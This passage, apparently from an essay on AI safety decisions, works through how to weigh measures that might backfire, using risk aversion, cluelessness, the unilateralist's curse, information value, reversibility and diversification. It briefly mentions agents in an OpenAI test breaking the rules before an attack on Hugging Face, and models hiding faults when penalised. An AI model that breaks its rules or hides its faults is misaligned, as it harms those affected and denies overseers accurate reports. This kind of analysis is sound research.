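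*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another 2026 post, also has no backfire term. Its middle estimate is a 50% chance that the whole field lowers the risk by 5%. In the comments, its author expected some people's work to be harmful on balance but noted that everyone seemed to disagree about whose. That disagreement makes it hard to choose q for any one project but is a poor reason to assume that q is 100% for all of them.

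A calculation that leaves out backfire implicitly sets h to zero. That is a very confident guess, since it means that none of the routes to backfire could do any harm on balance. A range of values for h is easier to defend and may be enough for a decision. In the table, when q is 70%, the break-even probability is 0.14% if h is zero and 0.25% if h equals g. A donor who puts p at 1% can therefore fund the measure without knowing where h lies between zero and g. But if the donor thinks q could be as low as 50%, the value of h may decide whether the measure is worth funding.

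## Deciding when the direction of the effect is uncertain

A measure can lower the risk of catastrophe on average and still have a large chance of raising it. The break-even formula uses only the average, so a possible rise in risk cancels an equally likely fall of the same size. Many people feel that causing a catastrophe would be worse than failing to prevent one, and want more than a reduction in average risk before they act.

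### Equal averages, unequal chances of harm

In a 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy tested how much this attitude matters. She invented twelve projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million, and simulated their value to people living in the next 120 to 180 years. If a project had any effect, that effect had either a 55% or a 90% chance of being good. She measured changes in risk in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion spent.

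Each of the three projects below has a 90% chance of having an effect. A backfire would raise the risk 0.1 to 0.6 times as much as a success would lower it. The last two columns give each project's value per $1,000, in years of healthy life. The values with aversion are weighted scores, which Duffy calculated by two methods.

| Project | Chance that an effect is good | Fall in risk if good (basis points) | Average fall (basis points) | Value without aversion | Value with slight aversion |
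|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 | about 2 or 30 |
| Scenario 5 | 55% | 1 to 10 | 1.5 | 200 | about −60 or −40 |
| Scenario 7 | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 | about −16 or 100 |

Scenarios 4 and 5 are almost equally good on average, but a slight aversion to making things worse makes scenario 5 worse than doing nothing. The same happened to every project with a 45% chance of raising the risk. Most projects with a 10% chance remained better than doing nothing under small to moderate aversion. Scenario 7 is an exception, since it was worse than doing nothing under one method even though it does far more good on average than the other two.

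Duffy points out that some of her assumptions favour these projects. She assumes that every project lowers the risk on average, and that a backfire never does more harm than a success would do good.

### Counting harm more heavily

The simplest way to represent this aversion is to count each unit of added risk λ times. With q, g and h as before, a free measure that has an effect is worth adopting if

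qg > λ(1 − q)h

Suppose one project has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by 1.5 basis points and a 10% chance of raising it by 0.75. Another has a 55% chance of lowering it by 4 and a 45% chance of raising it by 2. Both lower the risk by about 1.3 basis points on average. If harm counts λ times as much as benefit and λ is 3, the safer project scores 1.35 − 3 × 0.075, or about 1.1, and the riskier one scores 2.2 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.5. The riskier project's score is negative when λ is above about 2.4, and the safer project's score is negative only when λ is above 18.

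Duffy's results are harsher than this, partly because both methods in the table score a project by whether it actually prevents or causes a catastrophe. Almost any project will do neither, and common models of risk aversion give less weight to a small chance of the best result and slightly more weight to a small chance of the worst. One such model replaces the probability P of doing at least as well as a given result with a smaller number, such as P^1.2.

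If a project has a 55 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 22 in a million chance of causing one, it is more than twice as likely to help as to harm. Under that model, however, the chance of preventing a catastrophe counts as only about 8 in a million and the chance of causing one counts as 26 in a million, so the project looks clearly bad. With chances of 90 and 5 in a million, which count as 14 and 6, the project still looks worthwhile.

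Duffy also tried counting changes in the probability of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe followed. Scenario 5 then kept a positive value even under her stronger aversion. The projects that turned negative under it had both a 45% chance of backfiring and only a 20% chance of having any effect. Counting probabilities seems better for someone choosing a safety measure, since a change in probability is all that anyone can foresee.

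### Whether the aversion makes sense

Risk-sensitive decision theory offers a defence of caution. A moral theory may tell us which outcomes are better without telling us how to choose when we don't know what will happen. Most people would allow someone to save 40 lives for certain instead of taking a 50% chance of saving 100, although the gamble saves 50 on average. Risk-sensitive theory can support this choice by squaring the probability of saving the 100, which makes the gamble worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 lives, less than the certain 40. Its defenders see no reason why morality should forbid an attitude to risk that seems reasonable in ordinary life.

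The same reasoning shows that caution about how the future turns out doesn't always favour preventing extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 1% chance of a superb future worth 1,000, a 0.1% chance of a terrible one worth −1,000, and otherwise leads to a mediocre one worth 1. Survival is worth about 10 on average. With P² in place of P, it is worth about −0.9, so someone this cautious would prefer extinction. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory, or at least this much risk aversion.

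But this defence is about the state of the world, while the aversion in Duffy's table is about the difference a particular donor makes. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that people often confuse the two, and that being risk-averse about the difference one makes conflicts with true benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better.

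Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a measure has a 55% chance of lowering it to 9% and a 45% chance of raising it to 10.5%. With the measure, the probability of catastrophe is 0.55 × 9% + 0.45 × 10.5%, or about 9.7%. If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, everyone who cares only about the outcome should want the measure, however much they fear catastrophe. But someone who gives increases in risk three times the weight of decreases would refuse it, and so accept a 10% risk instead of 9.7%.

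The measure stochastically dominates doing nothing, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Greaves and colleagues prove that people averse to risk in the difference they make will sometimes choose a dominated option. Duffy's results fit the distinction between this kind of risk aversion and aversion to bad states of the world. When she modelled the latter, scenario 5 kept a positive value.

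Greaves and colleagues also show that when several such people each play safe, they can do less good together than if they had all taken the risk. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, say equal to losing a tenth of a life. A risky project saves either four lives or none, with equal chances, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. A donor who is averse enough to achieving nothing chooses the safe project, although it does slightly less good on average. If both donors do this, they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives, whereas choosing the risky projects would have saved four for certain.

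Something similar could happen if safety funders avoided rival approaches to alignment because each might fail, even though one of them was sure to work. The donors could avoid the problem by being risk-averse about their combined impact. Greaves and colleagues then ask why the group should include only those two donors rather than everyone. If it included everyone, the preference would start to look like ordinary concern for the world.

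The paper does not call the aversion irrational or immoral, and it allows that people may have a special duty not to harm others who never agreed to the risk. That view seems reasonable for a company about to run a dangerous test, but it is a weaker reason for a government to reject a measure that makes its own citizens safer overall.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

The arguments so far assume that someone can estimate the chance of backfire. The philosopher James Lenman doubted that we can know even roughly whether an ordinary act does more good than harm in the long run. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That delay can change which children they conceive, and a descendant of those children might become a dictator two centuries later.

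Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, rejects the claims that these distant effects fade away or cancel out. They don't fade away, because the number of people affected grows over time. They also can't be expected to cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would typically be about 80 units away from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit of helping one person across the road.

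The unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady cancel in expectation. For any story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Since the two stories are equally probable, they don't favor either choice, and we can decide by the foreseeable benefit.

Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which tells us to give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour one. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, we might give red a probability of one-half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much lower one, because there are many colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. She argues that we need some form of it to interpret a medical trial, and that it clearly applies in the story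 of the old lady.

She thinks a harder kind of case arises when we have reasons to expect systematic effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

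Most disputes about AI safety measures involve specific reasons to expect both help and harm. Preference training may have brought forward a commercial race, but it may also have given researchers several years to study a method that companies were going to use anyway. It is less plausible that abandoning the research would have brought the race forward. Cappelen and colleagues also give a general reason why safety measures might lead to a worse first failure. Such arguments don't cancel out merely because we can't decide between them. Saying that a measure has a 50% chance of helping would be a substantive claim, just as saying 70% would be.

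A decision-maker can use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Suppose a free measure's chance of helping is somewhere between 40% and 70%, and a backfire would do as much harm as a success would do good. The measure then lowers the risk on average at the top of the range and raises it at the bottom. Greaves describes a liberal rule that permits any option unless another is better at every point in the range, so both adopting and rejecting the measure would be permissible. Under a stricter rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better at any point, so neither choice would be permissible.

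The liberal rule gives little guidance here, but it does when every probability in the range favors the same choice. If the chance of helping were between 60% and 80%, the measure would be worth adopting even though the exact chance was unknown. Greaves also takes seriously the reply that a rational person should settle on a probability and act on it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

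### When any one group can act

Uncertainty about the direction of an effect is more dangerous when many groups can act without one another's consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much action even when every group is unselfish and has unbiased judgement, because the group that acts is likely to be one that has overestimated the benefits.

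Suppose five groups independently consider publishing a safety method that would also speed up capabilities. Its true value is −0.5, so publishing it is slightly harmful. Each group's estimate is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a group publishes if its estimate is positive. The chance that a particular group makes this mistake is 31%. The chance that at least one does is

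1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

If the true value were −1, the chance would be 16% for a single group and 58% for at least one of five. Requiring three of the five groups to agree would cut the 84% chance in the first example to about 17%.

A group can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own by asking what the measure is probably worth if every other group has a lower estimate of its value. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible measures are themselves normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and calculate that a group should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two groups, or above 1 when there are four. For a measure with a true value of −0.5, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the chance that at least one of four groups acts from 77% to 24%.

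The problem reverses when any one group can block a measure. If five countries must all approve a treaty whose true value is 0.5, and they make the same kind of errors, at least one will reject it 84% of the time. Giving every party a veto therefore protects against harmful measures but also blocks many useful ones.

Researchers disagree about how much the unilateralist's curse matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often keep it in check. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he expected all three conditions to apply to future AI.

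*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't support their principle of discouraging people from acting alone. Many useful things began with someone ignoring the majority. That is a good reason to tolerate dissent about ideas whose failures others can correct. It is a weaker reason when someone releases an open-weight model or publishes a dangerous method, because nobody can undo either.

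The model also assumes that groups make independent errors. Safety researchers often read the same arguments and know the same people, so they may all overestimate a measure together. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among researchers weaker evidence that the measure is safe. A better check would include people who are likely to be wrong for different reasons. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call for democratic and risk-averse decisions about existential risk, partly because they think the field's dominant approach recommends dangerous measures.

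### Who should have to prove what

Rejecting a measure because it might backfire also has an uncertain effect. If a measure has a 70% chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe, rejecting it has a 70% chance of leaving the risk higher than it would otherwise have been. A rule against every choice that might make catastrophe more likely would therefore forbid both adopting the measure and rejecting it.

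The meaning of "doing nothing" can be unclear. A company that has scheduled a training run would regard a pause as the new measure, while a regulator who thinks nobody should train such a model without permission would regard the training run as the new measure. Whoever chooses the baseline can put the burden of proof on the other side. Greaves and colleagues accept a "do nothing" baseline only for the sake of argument, and note that an aversion that depends on one faces a problem if no such baseline makes sense.

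A heavier burden of proof is easier to justify when a measure is hard to undo, when any one of many groups could take it alone (for the reasons Bostrom and colleagues give), or when the people proposing it would profit from it. These conditions apply to starting a new AI company at least as much as they do to research or regulation. They don't justify demanding proof that a measure is harmless, since few measures could meet that standard.

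### Studying the direction first

Sometimes the best response to uncertainty about the direction of an effect is to learn more before deciding. Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 percentage point and a 40% chance of raising it by 1. Adopting it now lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average. If a study first revealed the direction perfectly, decision-makers could adopt the measure only if it helped, which would lower the risk by 0.6 points on average, 0.4 more than adopting it now.

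A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is still valuable. There is a 48% chance that the measure is helpful and the result is favorable, and an 8% chance that the measure is harmful and the result is favorable anyway. Adopting the measure only after a favorable result lowers the risk by 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.4 points on average, twice as much as adopting it now.

The study is useful only if its result could change the decision. In this example, it has to be right more than 60% of the time. If the measure had a 90% chance of helping, it would still be more likely to help than to harm even after a negative result from the study above, so there would be no reason to wait for the study. Waiting can also reduce the measure's effect. If the delay halves that effect, the 80% study is no better than adopting the measure immediately.

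Some of the ways a safety measure can backfire are much easier to study than others. Researchers can test whether a training method improves a model's score in mathematics, or whether penalising a fault makes the model hide it, before they publish or use the method. But no experiment can show in advance whether founding a company will start a race. Historical cases and models of such races can reduce the uncertainty, but probably not by enough to change many people's minds.

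Information can also do harm when other people react to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a defender is worse off on average with an AI system that truthfully reveals what it knows in public than with no AI system, because an attacker sees the message too. In the race model, revealing every team's capability can raise the risk. A study of which safety methods speed up capabilities most would interest people who want faster capabilities, so the researchers might have to share its results selectively.

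### Taking steps that can be undone

When a study isn't possible, a small trial may reveal the direction of the effect. Take a measure with a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 point and a 40% chance of raising it by 1. Suppose a trial shows clearly which it does, and people stop a harmful measure after only a tenth of its full harm. The average fall in risk is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56 points, almost three times the 0.2 points expected if nobody could stop the measure.

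Reversing a measure that proves harmful works only if the harm shows up before it becomes permanent and someone is willing to act on it. A government can suspend a reporting rule that drives developers abroad, although the developers may not return. It can also write an expiry date into the law, so that keeping the rule requires a new decision. OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT, but Google and Microsoft would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot. OpenAI's staff also noticed agents breaking the rules weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but did not stop the test, although they could have.

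Bostrom and colleagues add that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form when people can undo one another's actions. Groups that disagree may waste resources reversing each other's work, and some damage may occur before anyone notices it.

### Combining measures

Spreading money over several measures can lower the chance that the whole programme backfires. Suppose ten small measures each have a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.1, independently of one another. Together they lower the risk by 0.2 points on average, the same as the single large measure above, but the chance that they raise it overall is about 17%, compared with 40% for the large measure. If a shared cause determines whether all ten work or backfire, the chance stays at 40%.

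Many AI safety measures could fail for the same reason. Interpretability research, preference training and automated alignment research might all do harm by speeding up capabilities, so a funder who supports all three has spread the risk less than it seems. Rules on large training runs are more likely to fail by moving development elsewhere. Combining such rules with research would therefore protect better against being wrong about either, unless a wider race made both backfire. Some measures can also directly limit the harm from others. For example, stricter containment can make safety tests less dangerous, and export controls on chips can limit the harm from a domestic rule that pushes development abroad.

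In the example, diversification doesn't increase the average benefit. It appeals to people who dislike the chance of making things worse, but Greaves and colleagues' criticism applies if each donor insists on a balanced portfolio of their own. A donor who splits a gift between two charities, each with an independent 50% chance of doing no good, lowers the chance of achieving nothing from 50% to 25%, but the world gains little if other donors already support both. A small donor can usually do more good by backing the most promising neglected measure, while the largest funders and governments watch for backfires that their measures have in common.
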